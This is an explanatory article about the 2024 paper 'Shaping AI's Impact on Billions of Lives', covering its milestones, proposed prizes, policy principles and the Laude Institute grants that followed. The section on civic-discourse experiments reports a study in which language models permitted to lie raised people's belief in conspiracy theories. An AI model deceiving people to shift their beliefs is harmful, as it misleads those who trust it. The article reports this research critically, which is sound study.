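# "Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives": the 2024 paper and its eighteen milestones for beneficial AI

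## Who wrote the paper in 2024, and what they set out to do

*Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* is a 30-page paper on how researchers could steer artificial intelligence (AI) toward the public good. Cuéllar, Dean and seven colleagues published it on December 3, 2024. They propose eighteen milestones, or predefined research targets, such as a tutoring tool for every child or a system that retrains low-paid workers within months. To draw people toward these targets, they propose prizes of at least $1 million each and new research centers, which they want wealthy technologists to fund. They also offer five general guidelines for directing AI and seven principles for governing it.

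On the same day, David Patterson, one of the nine, made the case to a wider public in an essay for *The Economist*, *An agenda to maximise AI's benefits and minimise harms* (2024). A revised 12-page version of the paper, under the same title, was the cover story of the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM* in January 2026. The reasoning is sometimes plainer in the revision than in the original, and in a few places it is different.

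### The authors and the people they interviewed

Patterson and John Hennessy are computer architects who shared the Turing Award, the highest honor in computing. In 2024 Patterson was a professor emeritus at the University of California, Berkeley, and a Distinguished Engineer at Google. Hennessy, a former president of Stanford, chaired Alphabet, Google's parent company. Jeff Dean was Google's chief scientist. Andy Konwinski had co-founded the data company Databricks and the AI search company Perplexity. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the only lawyer in the group, was a former justice of the California Supreme Court. He led the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy think tank, and sat on the board of the AI company Inflection. Pelonomi Moiloa ran Lelapa AI, a South African firm working on African languages that have little training data. The other three were professors: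 Finale Doshi-Velez of Harvard, who works on AI for healthcare; Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford, who works on trustworthy AI; and Emma Pierson of Cornell.

Six of the nine authors founded, ran, worked for or helped oversee a company with a stake in AI, including three at Google or Alphabet. The authors disclose most of this in the paper and on the project's website, Shaping AI, and state that the views are their own and not their employers'. These ties are relevant to what the paper says about regulation, though they don't refute its arguments.

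Two of the nine have since changed jobs. Cuéllar left Carnegie in July 2026, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) had announced in January, and took over a research center at Stanford. A month later he left to become chief global affairs officer at the AI company Anthropic, according to Social Science Space's *Cuéllar Leaving Newly Begun Post at CASBS for Global Policy Role* (2026). Dean left Google in August 2026 after 27 years. Ramesh (2026) reported in *Google chief scientist Jeff Dean leaves after 27 years* that his new startup, Discovery Loop, aims to automate scientific and engineering experiments.

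The authors worked on the paper for nine months and interviewed about two dozen experts. They spoke with former president Barack Obama about governance, former national security adviser Susan Rice about security, and Eric Schmidt, a philanthropist and former head of Google, about governance and science. They also interviewed the novelist Neal Stephenson, Anthropic head Dario Amodei, and the labor economists David Autor and Erik Brynjolfsson. Other interviewees included Salman Khan, who founded the online teaching organization Khan Academy, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

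Some of these conversations clearly shaped the paper. Jumper told the authors that AlphaFold depended on the Protein Data Bank, a public repository that biologists started in 1971 and that now holds some 200,000 structures. The authors conclude that more such curated data would open more of science to AI. Khan guessed that if every home were offered the world's best human tutors for free, perhaps 15% would let them in. From this the authors infer that an AI tutor will need teachers to get children to use it. The chapter on governance credits no particular idea to Obama or Rice.

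### The quarrel they wanted to escape

On the Shaping AI website, the authors trace the project to "a shared frustration over the polarized discourse on AI", which they describe as a standoff between accelerationists and doomers. Accelerationists want AI development to go faster and without restraint. *The paradox of AI accelerationism and the promise of public interest AI*, a critical article published in *Science* in 2025, says their view has gained ground in Silicon Valley over about three years and often treats technological stagnation as a greater danger than uncontrolled progress. "Doomer" is a nickname for people who believe advanced AI could destroy humanity. The British magazine *Prospect* explained the two camps through the 2023 boardroom fight at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, when the board briefly removed the chief executive, Sam Altman.

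The nickname is contentious. Relatively few people who raise safety concerns say humanity is doomed, as the newsletter Slow Boring pointed out, and nobody calls supporters of utility regulation "electricity doomers".

In the paper itself, Cuéllar and colleagues describe the two poles a little differently, contrasting a laissez-faire attitude with calls for "government overregulation". That disagreement is about how much the state should do, and only indirectly about how dangerous AI might become. In either version, they place themselves between the poles and urge people who build AI to work deliberately for the common good. They say that television, computers, nuclear power and the internet also provoked uncompromising positions in their early days.

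"Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives" describes what AI could do if researchers and policymakers deliberately worked to increase its benefits and reduce its harms, rather than forecasting what it will do if the market alone directs it. The milestones are therefore goals, and missing one would not show that the authors had been wrong about the world. The authors do, however, expect researchers to reach many of the eighteen within three to five years, which is a loose forecast.

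### What the paper covers and what it leaves out

The 2026 article is "by researchers and primarily for researchers", a phrase that Dean and Patterson, in *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of People*, also used to announce a talk at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum in 2025. That audience explains the choice of subjects. The authors picked seven fields in which they thought new academic research could make a difference:

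- jobs
- education
- healthcare
- science
- news, social networks and other sources of information
- entertainment and the media
- government, including national security and the question of open-source AI

Self-driving cars did not make the list, large as their effects may be, because companies were already investing billions of dollars in them.

Within these fields, the paper covers near-term AI, both generative (systems that produce text, images or sound) and predictive (systems that estimate an outcome from data, such as whether a patient will get worse). The authors spend one page on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across a wide range of tasks, and then set it aside. They return to it in a footnote on Amodei's hope that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five or ten, where they say that even this would not require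 AGI because the system would only have to be an expert in one domain.

Robotics is also outside the paper's focus. The authors expect robots to change physical work outside factories eventually, but perhaps five or more years after AI changes work done on a screen.

"Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives" includes an appendix that estimates AI's share of the world's electricity use. Data centers used about 1% of the world's electricity, according to the International Energy Agency, and AI accounted for less than 15% of Google's data center use in each year from 2019 to 2021. If Google was typical, AI used less than 0.15% of the world's electricity. The authors acknowledge that a cluster of new data centers can strain a local utility, but they consider the global problem modest.

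### Chips, cars and how technologies spread

"Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives" observes that commercial interest usually steers widely used technologies, such as cars and semiconductor chips. But the American government also played a large part in both industries, and the paper takes that history as a model for AI.

The government's main role in the early chip industry was as a customer. Early integrated circuits were slow and cost many times as much as the separate transistors they replaced, so hardly anyone wanted them except the builders of missiles and spacecraft, who needed to save weight and power. In 1962 the federal government bought almost the entire American output, worth about $4 million. NASA's Apollo Guidance Computer alone later used 200,000 chips at $20 to $30 each, according to *1962*, an entry in the Computer History Museum's history of the industry. By 1965 the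 Minuteman II missile program was buying even more. These orders gave manufacturers a reason to enter the business and enough volume to learn how to make chips cheaply. By 1968 sales had reached $312 million, and the government's share had fallen to 37%.

With cars, the government acted as a regulator, through the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The paper dates both agencies to the 1960s, which is slightly too early. Congress set up the first federal car-safety bodies in September 1966, but NHTSA took over their work only in 1970, as the National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records* shows, and President Nixon created the EPA in December of that year. The error does not affect the paper's argument that an industry can grow up alongside public oversight.

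The authors also draw different lessons from other technologies. In the 2026 article, social networking is their main example of an industry that released a product quickly without fully considering its effects on society. Mobile phones, by contrast, spread through poor countries without anyone's plan because they were useful and cheap enough, and the authors cite an estimate that every 10% increase in their use added 0.6% to the rate of economic growth there. They take from Stephenson a thought experiment about a stage actor in 1900 who learns that performers will one day work in a warehouse, with no audience, for a recording that thousands of theaters will show for months. The actor would have feared for the profession, but live theater still thrives on Broadway alongside film.

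### The five guidelines

Out of the interviews came five rules that the authors kept hearing in one form or another:

1. Design AI to work with people. A person and an AI system tend to make different mistakes, so the two together can often do better than either alone, and the person can step in when the system goes wrong.
2. Raise productivity where doing so creates jobs. These are fields with elastic demand, in which customers buy so much more when the price falls that the field needs more workers; the authors count education and healthcare among them.
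3. Remove drudgery first. People who have seen a tool take over their paperwork will be readier to trust a more ambitious one.
4. Expect the effects to differ from country to country.
5. Evaluate AI systems rigorously, both before and after people start to use them.

The third rule, about drudgery, is partly tactical. Doctors and nurses decide which tools enter a hospital, and teachers largely decide which are used in classrooms. Cuéllar and colleagues would therefore start with insurance forms, doctors' notes, lesson plans and grading, and leave diagnosis for later. They recall that IBM spent $100 million on an AI tutor that failed because many students would not use it. According to Mihai (2025), in *Shaping AI for the People*, Dean recommended the same order in Heidelberg. The 2026 article makes this rule part of the first guideline, leaving four guidelines.

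The fourth rule is based on a comparison of countries. The United States has 3.6 physicians for every 1,000 people and Honduras has 0.5, so an AI system with some medical expertise might threaten a professional's job in the United States but give patients in Honduras help they could not otherwise get. A layoff also does more harm in the United States than in Canada, though both are rich. Americans usually get health insurance through their jobs and can draw unemployment benefits for at most 26 weeks, while Canadians keep their health coverage and can draw benefits for up to 45 weeks.

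Under the fifth rule, the amount of evidence needed depends on the stakes. For a tool that helps with routine programming, "Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives" accepts relying on the market and observational studies. For schools and hospitals, it calls for randomized controlled trials, which assign people by chance to receive a tool or go without it, so that the difference in outcomes shows the tool's effect. The paper acknowledges that such trials are hard to run in American schools, where parents may object if their children land in the group that goes without. As a fallback, it proposes natural experiments, in which some school districts adopt a tool on their own initiative and statisticians later compare their students with similar students elsewhere.

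### Existing law first

"Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives" starts its policy discussion from the premise that much of the law AI needs already exists. Tort law makes a firm liable if it exposes others to unreasonable risks, whether or not it used AI. The Food and Drug Administration already oversees medical devices that contain AI, and fraud is illegal with or without a chatbot. Cuéllar and colleagues suggest that careful interpretation of such laws might handle 80% to 90% of the policy challenges. They give no calculation for the figure, and in the 2026 article they replaced it with "a large and underappreciated proportion".

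For the rest, they want new rules with narrow targets. Their main example is critical infrastructure. Before an advanced model helps run a power grid or air traffic control, they want someone to test it for safety and security and make sure a backup exists. They also worry about people stripping the safeguards from a model to build better cyberattacks, so they are cautious about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Still, they want any restrictions to preserve as much of the benefit of openness as possible.

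Two of the seven principles they offer policymakers are to rely on existing law and to fill the gaps. Another is to weigh benefits along with risks, since they think overlooking what AI could bring may be as serious an error as overlooking its dangers. They also think governments should assess the effects of AI broadly and publish the results, invest in national security and in public-interest uses that the market neglects, and keep revising their policies as the technology changes. The seventh principle, on bias, is the most technical. They want developers to test a system separately on different groups of people, because a good average can hide poor results for some of them, as happened with speech recognition that worked less well for Black speakers. Deleting race or sex from the data doesn't reliably remove bias, since a model can often infer them from other information. The 2026 article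 has a much shorter version of this principle and replaces "bias" with "unfairness".

To coordinate all this, the authors propose a public-private partnership, citing earlier ones in the chip and car industries as precedents. It would remove bureaucratic obstacles, ensure that the technology is safe, and let officials and the public see how it is developing. They think companies should take part because that would help the public trust AI systems. They ask government for cooperation rather than research money, which they hope to raise from people who grew rich in the computer industry, in part through the Laude Institute, a nonprofit that was about to launch when the paper appeared.

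## The eighteen milestones and the prizes meant to reach them

Cuéllar and colleagues propose two or three milestones in each of seven fields. They describe most milestones in one paragraph each, and only Rapid Upskilling has a numerical target.

| Field | Milestone | What it would do | Measure of success the authors give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Rapid Upskilling | Teach unemployed or low-paid workers an in-demand skill within months | A raise of at least $15,000 a year after three to six months of training |
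| Employment | Job Forecaster | Show workers in real time which jobs are growing and how to train for them | None |
| Education | Teacher's Aide | Take over the tedious parts of a teacher's work | Hours saved per week; teachers' satisfaction |
| Education | Empirical Education Platform | Let researchers run randomized trials across many kinds of schools | None |
| Education | Worldwide Tutor | Teach every child by smartphone, in the child's own language and culture | No target; market success and user surveys |
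| Healthcare | Healthcare Aide | Reduce paperwork for doctors and nurses | None |
| Healthcare | Narrow Medical AI | Do one important medical task | Number of patients who benefit |
| Healthcare | Broad Medical AI | Do many medical tasks, using images, lab results, records and genetic data | None yet; the authors say someone must first define benchmarks |
| Information | AI-mediated Platform for Civic Discourse | Mediate conversations between people who disagree | Breadth of topics; effectiveness relative to difficulty |
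| Information | Disinformation Detective Agency | Judge whether suspicious images are fake | None |
| Information | Controllable AI for Curating Information Consumption | Choose news and posts by balancing a user's tastes with learning and new viewpoints | None |
| Media | A Journalist's Aide | Mark statements in a draft that it cannot verify | None |
| Media | Copyright Detector/Revenue Sharer | Detect the use of copyrighted work and pay its owners | None |
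| Governance | Recent Government/Industry Collaborative Successes | Bring governments and companies together on AI policy and technology | None |
| Governance | Implementable AI Audits | Set out exactly how to audit an AI system | None |
| Governance | Equity-improving AI | Make government decisions fairer | Real-world evidence of improvement in "some measure of equity" |
| Science | AI Scientific Breakthroughs for the UN Sustainable Development Goals | Advance a UN goal, such as reducing hunger or poverty | An "important" breakthrough that helps with at least one goal |
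| Science | Scientist's AI Aide/Collaborator | Help with grant proposals, reports and new publications, and later with research itself | None |

### Which milestones a judge could call met

Some of the milestones without a measure would still be fairly easy to judge. Researchers could compare a Job Forecaster's predictions with what later happened to jobs, or plant errors in a news story and count how many the Journalist's Aide caught. For the Teacher's Aide, the authors do say what to measure, but not how many hours a week a tool would have to save.

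Two milestones are so broad that a lenient judge could have called them met before the authors proposed them. For Narrow Medical AI, the authors' example is a system that predicts which patients will get worse, for which they cite a 2020 study. For the UN goals, they ask for one important breakthrough, but in the same chapter they describe an AI model that forecasts river floods up to five days ahead and already covers hundreds of millions of people in over 80 countries.

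"Recent Government/Industry Collaborative Successes" is the vaguest of the eighteen milestones. Its name refers to past successes, although the authors want prizes to stimulate new work. Its description requires only collaboration that increases AI's benefits and reduces its harms, so almost any joint project would qualify. The milestone for equity-improving AI is more demanding because it requires evidence from real use, but entrants could choose whichever measure of equity made their system look best.

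### A tutor on every phone

The Worldwide Tutor would run on smartphones because so many people already have them. "Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives" gives a figure of about 6.8 billion phones for 7.8 billion people. It notes that software running on the phone itself could reach poorer students, and suggests basing the tutor's answers on textbooks to reduce made-up facts.

"Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives" presents the tutor mainly as a help to teachers, who have to keep the quickest children interested while supporting those who struggle. It argues that, since the aim is to help the teacher, market success and user surveys could largely replace randomized trials on students. This is a weak point because the proposal's stated purpose is to speed up every child's education, and teachers might well like a tool that keeps a class busy but teaches it little.

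The trials that the paper cites in favor of AI tutoring did measure learning. Harvard physics students with an AI tutor learned more than twice as much as students in an active-learning class, and in less time. In another trial, an AI system suggested advice for human tutors to pass on to schoolchildren. The gain was 4% overall and 9% for children whose tutors had lower ratings. Neither result shows what would happen if children around the world used an app on their phones. The authors also worry that if schools adopt AI tools unevenly, the gap between rich and poor students in the United States could grow.

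### Why the deepfake detectors would stay secret

A deepfake is an image, recording or video made with AI to pass as real. Companies that make image generators are in a good position to recognize the images their own systems produce. OpenAI built a detector that identified 98% of the images from its generator DALL-E and wrongly flagged only 0.5% of images not made by AI. It was less accurate on images from other generators. "Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives" argues that if every company built an accurate detector for its own system, investigators could use the detectors together to identify many deepfakes.

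Forgers could use the detectors too, by altering a fake slightly and retesting it until the detector let it through. The Disinformation Detective Agency would therefore restrict the tools to international organizations. When a political watchdog group or the police sent in an image, the agency would reply with the probability that it was fake. The authors borrow the idea from anti-doping programs in sports, where officials keep athletes' blood samples for years so that better tests can later expose cheating. The agency could likewise re-examine old images.

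Limiting the requests would also make the answers more reliable. Suppose someone ran OpenAI's detector on a million real photographs and 1,000 DALL-E images. It would catch 980 of the DALL-E images but also flag 5,000 real photographs, so about five out of six flagged images would be real. If watchdogs sent in only suspicious images, and half of those came from DALL-E, almost every flagged image would be fake.

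The plan still requires cooperation from every company whose generator a forger might use. Someone could make a deepfake with an open-weight model whose developer had supplied no detector. Secrecy would also make the agency's verdicts hard to check. A politician who disputed one a week before an election could not ask an outside expert to run the same test.

### Two experiments on difficult conversations

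For the civic discourse platform, the authors rely mainly on two experiments. In one, reported in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (2023), Argyle, Bail and colleagues recruited 1,574 Americans in October 2022 and paired people who disagreed about gun laws for an online chat. In some pairs, one person received help from GPT-3, an early language model. Before that person sent certain messages, GPT-3 offered three rewordings: one that restated the other person's point, one that acknowledged the other view as legitimate, and one that was more polite. The writer could send one of these, edit it or keep the original. Participants accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions.

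The suggestions mainly benefited the other person in the chat. Partners of people who received at least one suggestion rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher for respect and feeling understood. They also scored 2.5 points higher on willingness to respect political opponents in general, and about 6 points higher if the chat lasted long enough for all four planned rounds of suggestions. Only 44% of participants were in chats that long. As the researchers intended, the suggestions did not change anyone's views on guns. The researchers found no lasting effect when they followed up almost three months later. Cuéllar and colleagues describe the result as "much greater understanding", which is too strong for a gain of a few points that faded.

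In the other experiment, the AI did try to change people's minds. For *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100, then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, a later model, over about eight minutes. The researchers told the model to argue against each person's evidence. A control group chatted with it about something unrelated.

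Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first study, and by 12.3 points more in the second. In the first study, 27% of those who had discussed their theory ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the controls. The effect was still there two months later.

Those figures are from the original publication. The researchers later found that they had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. The journal *Science* published a warning while it checked the corrected analysis, as Phelan reported in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026. The main analyses now cover 2,044 people, down from 2,190, and still show a drop in belief of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan said in Retraction Watch's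 *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. The method also seems to work on new theories. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports that short AI conversations reduced belief in emerging conspiracy theories about the 2024 attempts to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 killing of Charlie Kirk.

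The same persuasive power can also do harm. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a model that argued for or against a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Models allowed to lie could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and people trusted AI more after a model had argued for the conspiracy. Telling the model to give only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracy. GPT-5.2, a newer model, almost always refused to argue for one.

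So a lot would depend on who ran the platform and how they instructed the AI. The milestone covers a platform that "mediates conversations or attitudes", which could mean helping opponents talk to each other, as in the gun experiment, or persuading people that they are wrong. Citizens might welcome the first but reasonably object to the second. The suggested measures, breadth of topics and effectiveness relative to difficulty, don't make clear which is intended.

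### Audits that someone could carry out

Governments and international bodies have already published frameworks for auditing AI, including Canada's directive on automated decisions, the World Economic Forum's guide to buying AI and guidelines for the European Union's AI Act. The authors complain that an auditor following these frameworks would often not know what to do, because they tend to be vague about how much expertise the auditor needs, which tests to run and what information to report. For Implementable AI Audits, a partnership of governments and companies would answer these three questions.

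A judge could easily check whether the partnership had published its answers, but would also need to know whether the audits worked. One test would be to give the same AI system to several teams of auditors and see whether they agreed. Another would be to hide known faults in a system and count how many the auditors found. "Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives" proposes neither test, and it doesn't discuss the risk that companies in the partnership would push for tests their own products could pass.

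### The one prize with full rules

Of the eighteen prizes they propose, the authors wrote out the rules for only one. The Rapid Upskilling prize would go to a course of three to six months for full-time workers who earn at most $30,000 a year. To win $1 million, a program would have to meet these conditions:

- At least half of the people who take the course finish it.
- At least half of those who finish earn at least $15,000 more in the following year.
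- At least 100 people succeed in this way.
- The program documents their pay before and after, for example with pay stubs and tax forms.
- The program explains how it could expand to hundreds of thousands or millions of people, and at what cost.

Judges would accept entries every May 15 until someone won, and they could give $100,000 to a program that came close. If a program exactly met the thresholds, 400 people would enroll, 200 would finish and 100 would get the raise, so it could win with a success rate of 25%.

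That might be a very good result, since "Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives" says that retraining adults has a poor record and that many current programs raise wages only modestly. But the rules do not require a comparison group, so the judges could not tell how many of the 100 would have got a raise anyway. Suppose 800 suitable people applied and a lottery gave 400 of them a place. If 60 of the 400 who missed out also gained $15,000, the course would account for only about 40 of its 100 successes. The paper calls for randomized trials in high-stakes fields, and a course that takes months of a low-paid worker's time seems high-stakes enough to justify one.

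The rules have other gaps. The authors added the condition on finishers to prevent cherry-picking, but a program could still cherry-pick at admission by choosing, say, recent graduates in temporary jobs. The milestone includes unemployed people, who don't fit the prize's description of full-time workers. The rules also don't require a program to use AI, so an excellent course with human teachers could win.

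A similar competition had already ended without a winner. In June 2020 XPRIZE, a nonprofit that runs large prize competitions, launched Rapid Reskilling for courses of 3 to 18 weeks. To win the $1.5 million grand prize, a team had to train 5,000 workers and place them in jobs in three industries within ten months. In January 2023 XPRIZE (2023) announced that no team had done so. It expected the workers the teams had placed to earn $20,000 a year more each, or $8.7 million in total, which works out to about 435 people. The finalists trained more than 3,500, according to XPRIZE's later summary. If both figures cover the same programs, about one trainee in eight benefited, half the rate that the Rapid Upskilling prize requires. Even that estimate relies on projected wages with no comparison group, and some of the workers would probably have earned more anyway as the economy recovered from the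 pandemic.

### How often prizes succeed

Cuéllar and colleagues do not mention Rapid Reskilling. To show that inducement prizes work, they list 18 other examples:

| Outcome in the 2024 paper | Prizes |
|---|---|
| Awarded (12) | Nine XPRIZEs, including those for private spaceflight, oil cleanup and children's learning; the Netflix Prize for predicting film ratings; the US military's self-driving challenge; the Kaggle data-science competitions |
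| Partly awarded (1) | Qualcomm Tricorder XPRIZE |
| Not awarded (2) | Archon XPRIZE for cheap, accurate genomics (2006–2013); Google Lunar XPRIZE for landing on the moon (2007–2018) |
| Ongoing (3) | XPRIZEs for rainforest surveys, carbon removal and quantum computing |

Two of the ongoing prizes now have winners. XPRIZE (2024) announced the rainforest winner on November 18, two weeks before the paper appeared. Team Limelight Rainforest received $5 million for surveying 100 hectares of tropical forest within 24 hours. XPRIZE awarded the carbon removal prize in April 2025. Webber (2025) reported in *Elon Musk-backed XPRIZE just doled out $100 million to carbon-removal startups* that more than 1,300 teams from 88 countries took part. Mati Carbon, which spreads crushed rock on farmland to draw carbon dioxide out of the air, won the $50 million grand prize. According to XPRIZE, each winning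 team removed more than 1,000 net tonnes in the final year. The quantum computing prize began only in 2024.

With these two awards, organizers have paid out in full on 14 of the 17 prizes that have ended or produced a winner. The paper cites its original list as evidence of "high success rates". But its authors chose the examples, 15 of the 18 came from one organization, and the Kaggle entry covers hundreds of competitions. By the paper's count, the US government alone has supported more than 1,300 inducement prizes, and a random sample of those would give a much better estimate of how often prizes succeed. The list shows only that people sometimes win such prizes, including for difficult problems.

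The authors' median of three years from launch to award also understates how long prizes take, because it leaves out those that nobody won. Of the 17 prizes, seven had a full winner within three years and 12 within five. That record reasonably supports the authors' hope of reaching many milestones in three to five years, but the prizes are a favorable selection.

Even a complete list of awards would not show how much of the work the prizes caused. XPRIZE credits the rainforest competition with 126 patent filings and more than 4 million hours of work by the teams, but some of those researchers might have done similar work without a prize. Measuring the prize's effect would require comparing progress on its topic with progress on similar topics that had no prize. The hours do show why sponsors like prizes, since the entire $10 million purse came to at most $2.50 per hour of work. The teams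 bore most of the cost, which favors entrants who already have money.

### Research centers alongside the prizes

Cuéllar and colleagues also propose funding temporary research centers for subjects with too little research. Each would bring together several disciplines for three to five years and then close. Their models include two earlier centers with five-year limits, the RADLab and the Par Lab. The RADLab produced Spark, a widely used system for processing large amounts of data, and the Par Lab produced RISC-V, an open standard for designing processors. As with the prize list, the authors picked these successes themselves, and they concede that neither may match the impact of their other example, the Unix project of the 1970s.

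A center would do research toward a milestone and could also write the detailed criteria for winning its prize, which most milestones lack. Teams competing for the prize would tell the center which problems were holding them up and turn its research into working products.

The authors would not let an organization that runs a center compete for the matching prize. This rule would stop it from writing criteria that suited its own entry and give it a reason to share its results, but could also keep the strongest research group in a field out of the competition. Since the authors would judge a center by how well it helped others compete, its staff would have some incentive to set a standard that entrants could easily meet. Someone independent of both the center and the contestants would need to approve the criteria before the competition began.

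## From eighteen milestones to four funded labs, 2025 to 2026

When the 2024 paper came out, its authors had no money for the prizes and research centers they proposed. Andy Konwinski supplied the first of it in June 2025, when he launched the Laude Institute with a pledge of $100 million. By November 2026, the institute had chosen four university labs for multiyear grants of $10 million each.

### Promoting the paper and recruiting applicants

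In the spring of 2025, Patterson and Konwinski toured leading computer science departments, including those at Berkeley, Stanford, MIT and the University of Washington. According to Laude Institute's *Announcing Moonshots // ONE* (2026), they went to introduce the grant program, hear early reactions and recruit applicants. Many academics therefore heard about the paper and the grants together, so the number who applied is not a good measure of how many agreed with the paper.

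The authors also tried to reach people outside computer science. After Patterson's essay in *The Economist*, they published a comic-book version of the paper in June 2025. In September, Dean and Patterson presented the four moonshots in Heidelberg. The revised article appeared in January 2026, after the deadline for the first grants.

In *The Future Is Being Shaped Right Now*, Konwinski (2025) traces the grant program directly to the paper. Six of the paper's nine authors have had a role at Laude. Konwinski founded it, Patterson and Dean joined its board, and Cuéllar, Hennessy and Koyejo became advisers. Besides Moonshots, Laude runs Slingshots, a program of small, fast grants. The first of these helped produce Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of how well AI agents work at a computer's command line. It went from idea to wide use in 126 days.

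### What the authors changed in the 2026 article

The authors merged two of the five guidelines and added ideas about how to fund research and reward researchers.

One addition is the advance market commitment, in which a buyer promises to purchase a product that does not exist yet if someone makes it. Cuéllar and colleagues say this approach helped the United States develop a COVID vaccine, and that NASA uses it with private rocket companies. Unlike a prize, which pays once, a purchase commitment can pay for every unit, so the developer has a reason to reach more people. The Rapid Upskilling prize, for example, would pay $1 million for a course that raised the pay of 100 workers. A state government could instead promise $5,000 for each worker whose pay rose by $15,000, up to 10,000 workers, so a developer who stopped at 100 would receive only $500,000.

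Cuéllar and colleagues also explain why they look to philanthropists for research money. Some people want a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory, with thousands of scientists and a budget of billions of dollars a year. The authors think the disruption of federal research funding has made such sums harder to raise than in 2017, when the idea first came up. They prefer small, temporary labs like the ones Patterson ran at Berkeley.

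Their evidence for this model is a table of the five most successful of the ten labs in Patterson's career. In the Laude Institute announcement of the first grants, Patterson traces more than a trillion dollars in economic value to $100 million of public investment in these labs, which would be a return of more than $10,000 on every dollar. That estimate depends on how much of an industry's value one credits to the lab where an idea began, and on how soon someone else would have had the idea. Because the labs ran on public money, their record is better evidence for small, temporary labs than for philanthropic funding.

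Another proposal is an "impact index" for researchers. Universities often judge academics by their citation counts or by the h-index, the largest number h for which someone has h papers with at least h citations each. Cuéllar and colleagues worry that this discourages useful work. They note that the most popular paper from perhaps the most influential project in their table has only 5% as many citations as the most-cited one. Laude's index would also count professional awards, popular open-source software, successful startups and recognition inside large companies. By April 2026, Laude had published trial profiles of individual researchers. These measures suit people who build software or found companies better than those whose research changes a law or shows that a popular product is harmful.

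The authors also changed some of their language about inequality. The 2024 paper includes a milestone for "equity-improving AI", while the main text of the 2026 article refers to fairness. The authors don't give a reason for the change.

### Four moonshots and three fields without one

Cuéllar and colleagues wanted to find a single goal for AI comparable to President Kennedy's 1961 call to go to the moon, but could not settle on one. Laude started with four, each close to one of the milestones:

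- **Workforce reskilling** is the Rapid Upskilling milestone, which the authors now describe as a way to counter job losses from AI.
- **A functional civic discourse by 2030** is the civic discourse platform with a deadline. The authors also suggest measuring how widely people use it.
- **Broad AI for healthcare practitioners** is Broad Medical AI. The system would also have to explain its recommendations.
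- **A century of scientific progress in a single decade** is closest to the Scientist's AI Aide/Collaborator, but takes its far more ambitious goal from Amodei's forecast.

Education, media and governance got no moonshot. The omission of education is surprising because the introduction to the 2026 article still lists a worldwide tutor among its leading examples. In healthcare, Laude passed over the Healthcare Aide, which would have reduced paperwork, although the authors advise developers to remove drudgery first. The broad medical system would do some clerical work, such as drafting radiology reports, but would also advise doctors at the bedside. The authors don't explain either choice. They may have thought paperwork tools needed less help from academic researchers.

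### The seed grants

Laude Institute opened its call for proposals in June 2025. Its *Moonshots* page offered two grants of $250,000 in each of the four areas. Each team's leader had to be a permanent faculty member affiliated with a computer science program in the United States or Canada. An organization that runs job training could not lead a bid, nor could a researcher in South Africa, even though the authors expect AI to do some of its greatest good in poorer countries.

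Laude says it received 125 proposals from about 600 researchers at 47 institutions, though its timeline gives the number of final applications as 120. In April 2026 it announced eight seed grants:

| Area | Project | Universities | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | Accelerating the Queen of Sciences | UCLA | An AI system that makes and proves conjectures as a mathematician would |
| Science | Actionable AI Weather Forecasts for Developing Economies | Chicago | Better forecasts for billions of people in regions with little weather data |
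| Healthcare | The Virtual Embryo | Stanford | A simulation of how mammalian embryos develop and where development goes wrong |
| Healthcare | JupyterHealth | UC Berkeley, UCSF | Open software that combines data from wearable sensors with medical records |
| Reskilling | Collaborative Intelligence for the Future of Work | Stanford | Measurements of how AI is changing more than 20 types of job, and tools for working with it |
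| Reskilling | ARISTOS | Carnegie Mellon | An AI teacher of practical skills such as drone repair |
| Civic discourse | Deliberation at National Scale | Harvard, MIT | Structured political discussion among millions of citizens at once |
| Civic discourse | Rebuilding Trust in Civic Discourse | Cornell | AI assistants and moderators for online discussion, with an independent auditor to check that the system stays neutral |

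Laude also gave $200,000 to each of four runners-up and $100,000 to each of 13 teams with honorable mentions. In total, it awarded $4.1 million to 25 teams, one in five of those that applied.

Several of the winning projects only loosely match their moonshots. The Virtual Embryo might help explain birth defects, but it is not a broad assistant for doctors. The Chicago project fits the milestone on the UN's development goals better than the one on scientific collaborators, and the team's monsoon predictions have already reached 38 million farmers. According to Laude Institute's *Collaborative Intelligence for the Future of Work*, the Stanford team will track the economic effects of AI in real time and build simulated environments in which people and AI systems learn to work together. This work resembles the Job Forecaster at least as much as Rapid Upskilling, while ARISTOS is closer to a retraining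 course.

The two civic discourse projects address problems that the milestone left open. Cornell's auditor would let outsiders inspect the system, which matters because a persuasive AI can spread false beliefs as well as correct them. The Harvard and MIT team aims to involve at least 0.5% of the American population, or about 1.7 million people, within five years. Reaching that target would show that people were willing to take part, but not that they understood one another better afterward.

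Each team had six months to write a paper defining its moonshot, build an open-source prototype, propose a lab, and design a benchmark and an inducement prize that others could use. In principle, the benchmarks and prizes would supply the measures of success that most milestones lack, though each team would be designing the test for its own prototype.

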